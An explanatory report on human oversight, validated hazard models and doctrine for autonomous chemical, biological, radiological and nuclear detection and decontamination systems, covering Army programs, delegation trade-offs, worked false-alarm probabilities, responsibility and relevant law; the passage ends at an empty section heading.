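# Human oversight, validated models and doctrine in autonomous response to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards

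## What autonomous hazard response is and who decides today

Autonomous hazard response is the use of machines to find, track or clean up a dangerous release with little step-by-step control by a person. The hazards are chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE). Examples include a leaking chlorine tank, a nerve agent, an infectious aerosol, a lost radiation source and an unexploded bomb. Soldiers, firefighters and civil protection agencies deal with these hazards. Much of the public detail on autonomous equipment comes from the US Army, whose programs mostly cover the first four types (CBRN).

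An autonomous system can act without further operator input once activated, whether or not an operator can override it. *Autonomy in Action* (Nino, 2025), an article from the Army office that buys CBRN equipment, defines such a system as a capability that can "independently detect, identify, and/or mitigate CBRN threats". The "and/or" makes this definition broad enough to include both a drone that only samples the air and a robot that sprays decontaminant over a truck, although a mistake by the robot would be much more serious than a wasted flight.

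The case for these machines is that they could keep soldiers farther from the hazard and take readings faster. Before choosing routes, protective clothing and medical measures, a commander needs to know what the substance is and where the contamination ends. According to Defence Blog's *Teledyne FLIR wins $11.2M to build CBRN sensor drone kits* (2026), soldiers in sealed suits and respirators have had to enter the area to take readings, which is slow and carries some risk even with the suits on. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, see possible gains from artificial intelligence in detection, decision-making and crisis response, along with new risks.

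### One chemical release, from first alarm to all-clear

Every response, whether manual or automated, follows roughly the same steps: detect a hazard, identify it, estimate its source, forecast its spread, choose a protective action, carry it out and stand down. Nino describes a scenario that involves most of these steps. A missile carrying a chemical warfare agent lands near a platoon, and the terrain, the wind and the way the missile detonates make the spread hard to predict.

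Samuels, in *Developing CBRN Situational Understanding for Decision Support*, describes using air-defence radar to track an incoming missile and point other instruments at the place where it will arrive, so that sensing can begin before it lands. One of these instruments is a hyperspectral imager, a camera that splits light into many narrow bands and compares the result with a library of known chemicals. It can identify a gas almost at once if it is pointed at the release when it happens. In a 2018 test at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army range, radar cued the imager, which detected a harmless stand-in chemical at 2.5 and 5.1 kilometres. Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures what droplets and particles scatter back. It shows where a cloud is and how dense it is, even when the cloud contains no gas for the imager to detect. Cheap microsensors along routes can cover ground that neither instrument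 has in view. People choose where all this equipment goes, and in Nino's scenario the platoon leader sends up a drone with chemical sensors to survey the wider area.

Samuels reproduces a lidar scan of two plumes, one from a simulated biological agent and one from a burning tyre. The scan distinguishes them by shape and density but doesn't identify what is in them. For that, a drone has to fly a detector into the plume or bring a sample back to trained operators with analytical instruments. The machine can therefore identify the substance in some cases, but a trained person still identifies samples brought back for analysis.

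The next step is to estimate the source term, which describes what was released, where, when and how much. Nobody measures this directly during an attack, so it has to be inferred from sensor readings, weather and whatever is known about the weapon. A hazard model then uses the source term to calculate where the substance will go and at what concentration or dose. Even a perfect model will put the cloud in the wrong place if the source term is wrong. Software can do both calculations far faster than a person with a map. A specialist contributes by noticing implausible inputs, such as a wind reading from the far side of a ridge, and by telling the commander how uncertain the forecast is.

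The platoon leader now has to choose a protective action, which is any step that reduces exposure, such as putting on masks, closing air intakes, sheltering or evacuating. Every option has drawbacks. Protective gear wears people down, and a detour may take the platoon somewhere more dangerous. In Nino's account, the machines supply timely information and the leader makes the decision. Nothing technical prevents software from giving the order to mask as soon as a forecast crosses some threshold, but people disagree about how much of this choice to hand over to software.

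Carrying out the action is partly physical work. Soldiers put on their own masks, but a robot can wash down vehicles and ground. In the scenario, the platoon leader may send one to clean whatever the platoon has to cross.

Nino's scenario ends one step before the stand-down, the decision to end a protective action or declare the alarm false. Somebody must still order it. A drone can fly the route again and report new readings, but a person then has to judge whether low readings mean that the hazard has gone or that the drone measured in the wrong place. An early all-clear can expose people who had been safe.

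### What four systems do by themselves

An automated action has a **human in the loop** if the system cannot carry it out until a person approves it. It has a **human on the loop** if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action. Both terms fit single actions better than whole machines, and the clearest example is a research robot.

In *UGV-CBRN*, Schwaiger, Muster and colleagues (2024) describe a tracked ground vehicle they built to support the Austrian Armed Forces in disaster response. It explores a building by itself, using laser scanners to map the walls and a Geiger counter to map radiation. The software estimates the radiation count in each cell of the map, including cells the robot never crossed, as a normal distribution N(μ, σ²), where μ is the best estimate and σ² is the uncertainty. If an obstacle comes within 10 centimetres, the robot backs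 up 30 centimetres and plans again, and it abandons the destination after a third failed attempt. An operator monitors the screen throughout and can intervene, an arrangement known as a human on the loop.

Sampling and valve closing work differently because Schwaiger and colleagues believe these tasks carry considerable responsibility. To take a sample, the operator starts each movement of the arm in turn and corrects its position using the camera. The arm wipes a swab across the floor and holds it in front of an onboard spectrometer, which identifies the chemical. To close a valve, the operator positions the gripper, closes it and turns it. The robot does neither task until a person commands it, which puts a human in the loop. This is partly for practical reasons, because valves differ in design and the operator had to correct the gripper's position in field tests.

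The paper states that manual input always takes precedence, but the design ranks one kind of manual input below an automatic routine. If the robot loses its connection, the routine sends it back to its starting point, and this ranks above any destination the operator sets on the map. Only direct driving commands cancel it. This hardly matters for a robot on its way home, but an auditor of a machine that sprays chemicals would want the order of precedence written out in the same detail.

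The US Army's **SkyRaider** is a multi-rotor drone made by Teledyne FLIR. The CBRN version carries interchangeable detectors for chemical, biological and radiological hazards and sends its readings to the maps and devices that units already use. Nino describes it as able to navigate to a target, avoid obstacles and finish its programmed mission even after it loses satellite navigation or communications. The Austrian robot does the opposite and turns back. Both choices are defensible for a machine that only observes. But nobody can stop the SkyRaider while it is out of contact, so during that time no human is on the loop in any useful sense, and the only human decision is what the operator approved before launch.

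The labels do not help much in establishing who decides. Nino calls the drone's operation autonomous. The maker's release, which I-Connect007 carried, calls the drone's CBRN search "semi-autonomous", and Defence Blog uses both words. Specification writers are better off listing each action, who approves it and who can stop it.

Of the three Army programs described here, only the **Autonomous Decontamination System** (ADS) physically acts on contamination. Nino says it is meant to clean chemical and biological contamination from important equipment, infrastructure and terrain. Army Times' *The US Army is seeking autonomous drones to clean up chemical weapons* (2026) reports that the Army is considering both airborne drones and ground robots, and wants a squad to be able to do the decontamination work of a platoon, a unit several times larger. Stratom (2026), a robotics company that won a contract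 to develop the system, promises remote, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, and says units will choose among them according to mission conditions. Units would therefore decide in the field how much human oversight to use, but Stratom does not specify who in the unit may make that decision.

**CBRN Support to Command and Control** (CSC2) is software that combines data from CBRN sensors with other data such as weather and position, estimates likely source terms, projects the hazard downwind and puts the result on the commander's map. It covers the middle of the chain, where the reasoning is hardest to check by eye. *CBRN Defense, Computer Software, and Command Decisions* (Burkhalter, 2023) presents it as a way to give commanders CBRN knowledge whether or not they have a specialist. Samuels emphasizes that specialists need to understand the limits of each data source to advise commanders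 properly, and that they remain responsible for using the tools well. The two accounts are in some tension, because a commander without a specialist gains the most from the software but is also the least able to tell when its forecast is wrong.

In all four descriptions, people choose the protective action, and no machine orders anyone to mask, shelter or leave. The machines search, map and calculate, and ADS is meant to clean.

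### Demonstrated, ordered and fielded

Announcements about this equipment often do not distinguish between a prototype shown at a demonstration, a signed contract and a working system that a unit already has. The latest reported stage of each system is as follows.

| System | Latest reported stage | Reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkyRaider CBRN kits | Order for more than 45 kits, $11.2 million, deliveries due to begin in the second quarter of 2026 | June 2026 | Defence Blog |
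| Autonomous Decontamination System | Development contract | April 2026 | Stratom |
| CSC2 | Established program with software releases in stages; further tests planned for its newest link | July 2026 | Danfelt (2026), in *CSC2 ‘Breaks Out’ at Historic Army Hackathon, Operation Jailbreak* |
| UGV-CBRN | Research prototype, field trials in 2023 | 2024 | Schwaiger and colleagues |

SkyRaider is the closest of the three machines to regular use. US infantry already use the basic drone. Defense Advancement's *Teledyne FLIR Defense Awarded $13 Million Pentagon Contract for Remote CBRN Detection* describes an earlier order for four aircraft and six of each sensor package, with first deliveries planned for autumn 2023. The 2026 order is for more than ten times as many aircraft. Army Technology and Defence Blog give the same delivery schedule, but neither report establishes that a unit has the new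 kits. The same Army program pays the engineering company Draper for drones that work as a team, with mature prototypes due for government testing in 2026.

Autonomous decontamination is less developed. The Army had ADS at a technology demonstration in May 2023, but in February 2026 it was still asking industry for information about how to build such a system. The Army's chemical and biological research centre has produced two related prototypes. Mobility Engineering Technology's *DEVCOM CBC Innovates and Integrates through Autonomous Technologies* describes one that identifies, maps and decontaminates combat vehicles. The other is an automatic applicator on an eight-wheeled vehicle, and the U.S. Army's *DEVCOM CBC Assists in Showcasing Autonomous Decontamination at MSPIX 2025* (2025) presents soldiers' comments on it as input for the next version.

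CSC2's status is less clear. It began its execution phase in May 2022, and a proof of concept in August 2023 sent sensor data from the field to the map displays of the different armed services. Samuels writes of "deployed computational systems" that the program keeps updating, so some of it is evidently in use. In June 2026 engineers connected CSC2's warning and hazard-prediction functions to Lattice, command-and-control software from the defence company Anduril, as part of an air-defence platform. Danfelt reports that the Army plans to rigorously test and validate such new connections before operational deployment. The connection could matter a good deal, since the radar cue in Samuels' relay comes from air defence.

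In September 2025, the Army also ran seven reconnaissance systems through two and a half weeks of joint scenarios with 27 soldiers at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. Nino (2026) reports in *Orchestrated for Impact* that the systems exchanged information successfully and that the soldiers gave useful feedback. The article gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and one organiser says the purpose was to learn about the systems while they were still in development.

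UGV-CBRN is still a laboratory prototype. Its trials took place at a disaster-relief training area and a decommissioned nuclear power plant, with real radiation sources and a powder to sample, but no chemical release. In the outdoor trial, an operator steered it towards the source. Bright light disturbed the laser scanner, the geometric map broke into fragments, and the radiation map showed a dumbbell-shaped peak, although there was only one source. The gripper can produce enough force to turn a valve, but its materials are too weak for the job.

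The equipment the Army is issuing or preparing to issue is more conventional. *CPE CBRND Flexible Acquisition Strategy Accelerates Fielding* (DVIDS, 2026) lists a commercial chemical detector, the AreaRAE, among the items being fielded. *Innovative Decon System a "Game Changer" for CBRN Operations* (Burkhalter, 2026) describes a decontamination sprayer operated by soldiers, with three versions planned for special operations forces by fiscal year 2028.

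### Three separate questions

Human oversight, validated models and doctrine bear on different aspects of whether it is acceptable to let one of these systems act by itself.

- **Is someone answerable?** There should be an accountable commander: a named person, military or civil, who has authority over the system's actions and must answer for them. An operator at the screen may or may not be that person.
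- **Is the forecast good enough?** Validation means measuring how closely a model matches reality for a stated use. Accreditation is an authority's formal decision that the model may be used for a stated purpose. Validation supplies evidence; accreditation is a ruling on that evidence, and an authority can rule badly.
- **Is the action one that the organisation has approved?** Doctrine is the published and approved guidance on how a force or service acts, including who may decide what.

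A hypothetical air base shows how an autonomous response can have an accountable human and an approved action but still fail because its model was not validated for the site. The base's software closes the air intakes of buildings when sensors and a hazard model indicate that toxic gas is approaching. The base commander has signed for the system and is accountable for it, and the base's emergency plan lists closing the intakes as an approved action. But the model was validated on flat, open ground, and the base lies in a narrow valley. One night the model predicts that the gas will move east, so the software closes the intakes there and leaves them open at the clinic to the west. The gas moves west instead, and the clinic's patients breathe it.

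In another version of this case, the base has a model that works in valleys. During maintenance, a technician changes the software from requiring approval to acting automatically, and nobody with authority over the base knows. The next forecast is correct and the intakes close as planned, but no accountable commander has agreed to let the system close them without approval. If it shuts off the clinic's ventilation over a false alarm a week later, people will argue about whose decision that was.

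A commander with a good model might add a function that opens the gates and directs everyone onto the public road. Even if the forecast is right and the commander is willing to take the blame, the civil police are responsible for evacuation along that road. They have not agreed to the plan and may be sending ambulances the other way.

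## Choosing which actions to delegate and who answers for them

Specialists disagree about whether machines should start protective actions themselves. A person who takes five minutes to check an alarm may leave no time to close a vent. But most alarms are false, and some protective actions hurt people. It is also harder to say who answers for the result when no person made the choice at the time.

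### How far three proposals would go

In 2025, William King spoke to the CBRN community of the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a US trade body, in favour of letting machines act first in some emergencies. His remarks, in NDIA's *CBRNE Readiness in the Age of Edge Decision-Making*, support systems that may "act within bounded autonomy before human adjudication" because seconds matter in some releases, such as a biological aerosol or the detonation of a radiological device. He would require someone to set the limits of the machine's response beforehand, the machine to follow legal and ethical rules, and an auditor to be able to trace the reasoning behind each alert or action.

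King's main precedent, the US bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 (Operation Midnight Hammer), is weak. He credits its success to AI that planned routes and chose targets, but he relies on unnamed open-source intelligence and says that software "likely" computed the routes. Even if he is right, planning a bombing raid is a poor guide to how software would handle an unexpected gas alarm. King also never lists the actions he would delegate.

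Jędrasiak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Supported Field Recognition of Biological, Chemical and Environmental Threats*, takes nearly the opposite view. Writing for uniformed services and civil protection in wartime, he has a legally responsible commander decide on warning, sampling, isolation, quarantine, evacuation, closing water intakes, entering a contaminated zone and stand-down. The software ranks places to search, points out missing information and drafts briefings, and a person treats all its output as hypotheses to check.

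He ties each step to the strength of the evidence. An unverified report justifies only observation and a check of the data. If the report fits the weather and the materials stored at nearby plants, staff issue an alert and run a cautious forecast. Imagery, sensor readings or repeated independent reports justify sending drones and taking samples. Public warning and isolation require field measurements, laboratory results or patients with matching symptoms. If verified measurements contradict the signal, the commander stands down and keeps the records.

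Jędrasiak's sequence suits a slow or ambiguous event. Fever and diarrhoea after an attack on a waterworks could come from bad sanitation, and acting on the wrong explanation wastes scarce help. This ambiguity also weakens King's biological example, because seconds matter less when nobody can recognise the release that quickly. But a chlorine cloud can cross a housing estate before anyone has confirmed it, and the sequence would then deliver the warning too late. Jędrasiak recognises this danger but doesn't say how to shorten the sequence for a fast-moving gas. His framework comes from a narrative review of 56 sources. He claims no measured benefit and wants the safeguards tested in exercises before they are used in a real incident.

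*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) falls between the two. It covers robots and AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supply, and describes four modes of oversight. Two are the familiar human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop modes. In the fully automated mode, nobody is routinely involved, but the system operates within safety limits and has a fallback. In the human-in-command mode, people set the goals, limits and escalation thresholds, and the machine works within them.

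The choice among these modes depends mainly on the task, the risk and the consequences of an error, but also on response time. Full automation suits tasks like balancing an electrical load within milliseconds. Steady operation requires a person on the loop, while restoring a service or making a high-consequence decision requires one in the loop. Crises require human command. A system can use several modes at once for different functions.

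Their criteria can conflict, though. Toxic gas may reach a hospital's air intake before a person can decide how to respond, which favours automation, but the high consequences favour requiring human approval. Sharma and Pursiainen give no numerical threshold or rule for resolving such conflicts. Their paper is conceptual, so it has no trial results that could resolve them either.

### The same actions under each position

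None of these papers works through a list of CBRNE actions, so most entries in this table apply a paper's general rule to a case it does not discuss.

| Action | King, for NDIA | Jędrasiak | Sharma and Pursiainen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly a survey | Machine | Machine proposes; unclear whether it may launch | Machine, with a person watching |
| Take a sample | Machine, if speed matters | Person | Machine, with a person watching |
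| Decontaminate a parked vehicle | Speed gives little reason to delegate | Not listed | Machine, with a person watching |
| Close one building's air intakes | Machine | Not listed | Machine, perhaps with nobody watching |
| Tell a unit to mask | Machine | Person, if this counts as a warning | Unclear: urgent but consequential |
| Close a town's water intake | Unclear | Person | Person approves |
| Order an evacuation | Unclear | Person | Person approves |
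| Stand down | Unclear | Person | Person approves |

The three positions are closest on survey flights, though Jędrasiak says in one place that the system should send drones where the map is most uncertain and in another that a person should review each proposed task. Anyone adopting his framework would have to choose between the two. In two of the three positions, it is fairly clear who would decide on an evacuation. King, the exception, wants software to work out the best routes but does not say who gives the order.

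The real disagreement is over masking and air intakes. Jędrasiak reserves the closing of water intakes for people but does not mention air intakes. The difference may well be justified, because shutting off a town's water affects thousands of people, while closing a building's vents for ten minutes makes the rooms stuffy. His rule on warnings also needs a narrower reading. It makes more sense for a public warning that sends a whole district indoors than for a smoke alarm, which warns everyone in a building automatically and which few people think an official should approve.

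### Sorting actions by four questions

A specification writer can place an action by asking four questions about it.

1. **Can someone undo it, and how quickly?** A vent reopens in seconds. Decontaminant that has soaked into a radio may have ruined it. People can return after an evacuation, but nobody can undo a road accident on the way out or the effect of moving a fragile patient.
2. **What does it cost if the alarm is false?** The answer should include lost work, damage, injuries and lost trust. Jędrasiak points out that a needless evacuation uses up vehicles and shelter places as well as public confidence.
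3. **How much harm does delay do?** This needs a time. "Urgent" is no use to a programmer, whereas "the gas reaches the vent two minutes after the fence-line detector responds" is.
4. **How many people does it affect, and does the commander have authority over all of them?** An order to a platoon differs from an order to a town, even when both groups face the same gas.

An action is a good candidate for delegation if someone can quickly reverse it, a false alarm does little harm, delay does serious harm and few people are affected. Sending up a survey drone usually qualifies, but not over a crowded street, where a crash could injure people. Closing one building's vents qualifies if the building can do without outside air for a while. An operating theatre or a laboratory with fume cupboards may need a constant supply.

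The answers should not simply be added into one score, because a high score for urgency could then outweigh the fact that an action is irreversible or affects people outside the commander's authority. A person needs to decide on those actions, however urgent they are, and the designer's job is to make that decision quicker. For other actions, combining the answers numerically helps.

Stand-down needs its own entry because reversing a harmless action can be dangerous. Closing a building's vents on a false alarm causes slight discomfort, but reopening them while gas is still outside could poison everyone inside. It is reasonable to let software close the vents but require a person to reopen them.

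### What one alarm is worth

The numbers here are invented to show the method. Suppose a base has a real release on 1 day in 10,000. Its detector catches 95% of releases and gives a false alarm on 1% of the days without one. Over 10,000 days the base should expect one release, which the detector will probably catch, and about 100 false alarms. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

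(0.0001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0094

About 0.9% of alarms, or 1 in 106, are real. The detector is rather good, but releases are so rare that false alarms far outnumber real ones.

An alarm that is probably false can still justify action if the probability of a release, multiplied by the harm the action would avoid, exceeds the harm the action would cause. Suppose a single alarm means a release is about 0.9% likely, and acting in time would avoid 1,000 units of harm. Acting would then avoid about 9 units on average. That justifies closing the air intakes, which causes 1 unit of harm, but not evacuating, which causes 100.

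The same result holds over a year. The detector sounds about 3.7 times, and almost all of these alarms are false. Evacuating each time would cause about 370 units of harm and prevent about 35 on average. Closing the vents each time would cause less than 4 units and prevent the same amount.

If a second detector also sounds, and its errors are independent of the first's, the chance of a real release rises to about 47%. Acting is now worth about 474 units, which easily justifies evacuation. An alarm is 95 times as likely on a day with a release as on a day without one, so two independent alarms multiply the odds of a release by 95 twice.

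The starting probability matters just as much. If intelligence staff expect an attack and put the chance of a release today at 1 in 100, a single alarm has a 49% chance of being real. With the same detector, the same rule would then recommend evacuating after one alarm. Whoever is allowed to change the starting probability in the software strongly influences what the machine does, and the commander should know who that is.

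### When two alarms count as one

The rise to 47% depends on the detectors making their mistakes independently. Suppose both hang beside the same loading bay and respond to diesel exhaust. A lorry that sets off the first will also set off the second, so the second alarm adds almost no evidence of gas.

The effect can be calculated from how often the second detector also gives a false alarm when the first one does. If their errors are independent, this happens 1% of the time. The table shows how the effect changes as this rate rises, assuming the second detector still catches 95% of real releases.

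| Evidence | Chance of a real release | Expected harm avoided | Close intakes (cost 1)? | Evacuate (cost 100)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.9% | 9 | Yes | No |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 47% | 474 | Yes | Yes |
| Two alarms, second joins 10% of false alarms | 8.3% | 83 | Yes | No |
| Two alarms, second joins 50% of false alarms | 1.8% | 18 | Yes | No |
| Two alarms, second joins 95% of false alarms | 0.9% | 9 | Yes | No |

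A small overlap in the detectors' false alarms is enough to reverse the decision. In this example, evacuation is worthwhile only if the second detector also sounds during fewer than about 8% of the first one's false alarms. A designer who has not measured that overlap cannot justify entering 47% in the software.

Jędrasiak warns that combining data without tracking where each item came from can amplify errors, for example when residents' reports are duplicated across social media. If one person reports an odd smell and five people repost it, a program that doesn't trace the posts to their source counts six witnesses. The remedy is to record the origin of each report and to choose a second detector that works on a different physical principle in a different place. Even then, a large fire could set off both, so the test for independence has to use real false alarms from the site.

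### Whether to wait for a person

An action that passes the cost test is worth taking, but the test does not show whether the machine should take it alone. A person who checks the alarm first may catch a mistake, but people may be breathing gas during the check.

Let p be the chance that the release is real, C the cost of acting on a false alarm, f the share of false alarms the person would catch, and L the harm that builds up while the person checks. Waiting is worthwhile when

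(1 − p) × f × C > p × L

If a person catches 90% of false alarms and never rejects a real one, which is a generous assumption, checking a single alarm before closing the vents is worthwhile only when the delay loses less than about 95 of the 1,000 units at stake. The machine should close the vents itself if the gas will arrive in two minutes and the check takes five, but there is time to ask a person if the gas is an hour away. For an evacuation, skipping the check would make sense only if the delay lost more than about 9,500 units. Only 1,000 are at stake, so a person should always check before an evacuation.

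After two independent alarms, skipping the check before an evacuation would be justified if the delay caused a loss of more than about 100 units. In a fast release, the calculation could therefore favour letting software order the evacuation. The case for keeping a person in charge has to rest on factors the formula omits.

The formula omits the chance that the forecast is wrong. The example counts 1,000 units of avoided harm from evacuation, but evacuating people into the path of the cloud would add harm. The formula also doesn't distinguish the people who are harmed from those who benefit, so an injured driver and a protected office worker go into the same sum. Nor does it include whether the police have agreed to direct the traffic. An urgent evacuation may still be right, but a person with authority should judge these things, and sheltering indoors may give that person time to do so.

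### What the accountable commander needs

A commander named on a form is accountable in any useful sense only if they also have authority over the action, understand what the system can and cannot do, can prevent or stop the action, and have a duty to explain what happened.

Choosing which actions to delegate starts with authority, because nobody can delegate a power they lack. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets US policy on AI in national security, defines the chain of command as the designated succession of people who exercise authority, direction and control. An air base commander has authority over the base's vents through that chain, but not necessarily over the public road outside.

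The commander should know the system's false-alarm rate, the conditions in which it has been tested, and the cases in which it fails, but does not need to understand its code. A commander who thinks an alarm means a 95% chance of gas, when the chance is actually 0.9%, has approved something other than what the machine will do. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) reproduces the department's AI principles, under which personnel should have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology and how it operates. That wording leaves the standard open, so the organisation has to write down which facts the commander must know.

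In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) of the US National Defense University give the fullest account of control. They want commanders to be able to start, monitor, redirect and terminate what a system does. The system should make its errors noticeable early enough for someone to respond. When an action takes less time than a person needs to react, a stop button does little, and the commander controls the action by approving it in advance. Whether operators can intervene in the time they have is an empirical question that depends on their training and workload.

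Annett and Giordano accept that human review slows a system down, but argue that the delay improves judgement. Their argument is strongest for weapons, where waiting may spare someone the weapon would have killed, but in a gas release waiting may harm the people the system is meant to protect. They allow more latitude for classifying sensor data than for engaging targets, but closing a vent is neither. Their reasoning supports matching oversight to the possible harm, but it does not show that every protective action needs human approval.

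Meeting the duty to explain requires records. Annett and Giordano want a continuous archive of what the system did, how it decided and what operators entered. Jędrasiak proposes logging each alert's data, model version, confidence, time, operator and command decision. Without such records, a commander could accept responsibility for an accident but be unable to tell the injured why it happened.

### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

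Some philosophers doubt that a person can fairly answer for an autonomous machine. In *The Responsibility Gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) starts from the usual view that people are responsible only for what they can control and foresee. A machine that keeps learning after it is built may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted or controlled, so blaming either of them seems unfair. The machine can't be held responsible, so nobody answers for the harm.

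Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. He argues that no one can fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon, because the programmer may have warned of the risk, the commanding officer could not control what the machine chose, and punishing a machine is meaningless. Since he thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for deaths, he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

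His conclusion does not apply directly to a system that closes vents, because it does not choose whom to kill. Matthias's argument does apply, but only to some designs. A program that closes a vent at a fixed concentration will still do so next year, and its owner can find out what it will do. King asks for models that keep adapting to the environment and to an adversary. The responsibility gap is most plausible for such systems, so answering Matthias matters more for King's proposal than for the others.

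One answer is to limit what the machine can do, even if nobody can predict what it will calculate. Schraagen argues in *Bounded Autonomy* that no system is autonomous without qualification. His example is the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. People switch it on and set the speeds and angles of approach it will respond to. It then finds and fires at matching targets by itself, and can destroy a friendly one. A forecasting model that learns has similar bounds if people connect it only to a building's vents, because it can only open or close them, however unexpected its estimate may be.

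Another answer is that the commander accepted a known risk. Someone who installs a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can foresee that it will go wrong, though not on which day, and can answer for taking that risk. Defenders of the gap argument can reply that answering for a reasonable gamble is different from answering for the particular injury that followed. That seems right about blame. The distinction matters less for an organisation that wants someone to investigate, explain, compensate and fix the fault, since a person can do all of that without being morally guilty.

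Annett and Giordano propose sharing responsibility along a chain of designers, operators and commanders. This is realistic because each of them affects the outcome, but it also makes it easy for each to blame the others. That is a good reason to keep one named commander who must answer first and has the power to demand answers from the rest.

Naming someone creates the opposite danger, that the nearest person can be blamed for something they may have had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares operators of automated systems to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. An operator who becomes a **moral crumple zone** takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

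One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a control panel light showed only that the system had signaled it to close. Operators misread the state of the reactor and received much of the blame. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to take over without warning in a confusing situation.

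Operators sometimes make serious mistakes, and Elish's description of them as crumple zones doesn't excuse those mistakes. The crew of flight 447 handled the aircraft badly, but a person can make a real error in a situation that someone else made much harder than it needed to be. Removing the operator doesn't solve the problem, because blame can just as easily fall on a junior officer who signed a checklist.

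One test for a hazard system is to compare the blame each person would bear with the control they had. If an operator has twenty seconds to veto an action, cannot see the wind data and has no authority to change the threshold, the person who approved the threshold should answer for it, not the operator. The operator can still answer for ignoring an obvious fault or leaving the post.

### What the law covers

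The European Union's AI Act applies to some civil systems. Its Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. As Sharma and Pursiainen explain, the Act does not ban fully automated operation. Where relevant, it calls for built-in limits that the system cannot override, and for overseers with suitable competence, training and authority.

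Those duties depend on whether the AI is classed as "high-risk", a category that covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. A water company's automatic intake valve could well qualify if it uses AI, but a gas alarm with a simple fixed threshold may not count as AI. A fire service buying a plume forecaster would need legal advice on its particular use.

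Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army's decontamination robot would therefore fall outside the Act, but the exclusion might no longer apply if a civil agency borrowed the robot to clean a railway station. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Article 14 is among those duties, so it describes what a buyer will need but cannot yet enforce.

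Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the best-known US rule on military autonomy, requires autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It expressly excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover most drones that sample air or robots that wash vehicles. The directive is therefore not proof that such a machine has human oversight, and it does not ban letting the machine act alone.

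The directive is under revision. NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June 2026, making the update due by 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July, so anyone relying on the 2023 text should check that it remains in force. Congress may also write part of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a June 2026 Senate committee draft that would require commanders and operators to keep ultimate responsibility for the use of force.

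A revision could affect hazard software in marginal cases. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the whole kill chain, the linked steps from finding a target to striking it. Engineers have already connected the Army's CSC2 hazard software to an air-defence platform. If the Pentagon adopted a broad definition, a program office might have to show that hazard warnings on such a platform play no part in choosing targets.

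NSPM-11 covers more than the weapons directive. It requires all AI that US national security agencies adopt to be reliable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. These requirements would apply to AI in an Army detector or decontamination robot. But the memorandum doesn't specify which protective actions need approval, and its clause on commanders' accountability concerns civil liberties and privacy. It also replaced NSM-25, the 2024 memorandum that Sharma and Pursiainen use as their American example, so their comparison of European and US policy is partly out of date.

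This leaves much of the detail to contracts and local orders. The 2023 directive has useful wording for both, even for machines it does not govern. It requires a weapon to finish its task within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, to stop or ask the operator. It also calls for controls that show which actions belong to the operator and which to the system. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, a substantial change to the algorithms or the operating environment requires a new review. A buyer could put all these terms into the contract for a decontamination robot.

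## Checking that the hazard models are good enough to act on

The calculations that favour closing a vent or ordering an evacuation rely on the forecast putting the gas in the right place. On open ground, the better hazard models usually predict the highest concentration at a given distance to within a factor of two. They are less accurate among buildings, and even less accurate for one particular building. How accurate they need to be depends on what the software will do with the forecast.

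### Verification, validation and accreditation

The US military puts its models through three checks. The current rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), also known as Instruction 5000.61.

**Verification** checks whether the software does what its designer specified. For example, a tester might confirm that the simulated cloud contains as much gas as the source released. A model can pass verification and still be useless, because the software may correctly implement a bad equation.

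Validation then compares the model with reality, and accreditation is the official decision on the result. The instruction limits both to one intended use and requires a record of who made the decision.

An intended use has to specify the class of problem, how people will apply the model and the kind of output they need. For an air base, it might read: "Within one minute of a detector alarm, forecast whether chlorine will exceed a stated concentration at the intakes of buildings 1 to 12 in the next ten minutes, by day or night, so that software can close the intakes without approval." Accreditation for planning exercises would not cover this use, because planners need to know what usually happens over many releases, and closing the intakes depends on a forecast for twelve specific places during a single release.

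Air is turbulent, so two releases in apparently identical weather produce different clouds, and many models predict only the average cloud. The *Standard Guide for Statistical Evaluation of Atmospheric Dispersion Model Performance* warns that evaluators have sometimes unknowingly tested models on things the models were never meant to describe.

The instruction calls for effort in proportion to the importance and risk of the decision, and for a record of the model's version, intended use, acceptance criteria, data and limitations. It sets no accuracy figure, so whoever is responsible for the action has to set the acceptance criteria. An auditor can start by comparing the version number in the accreditation record with that of the model running on the base.

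### How the models work and what throws them off

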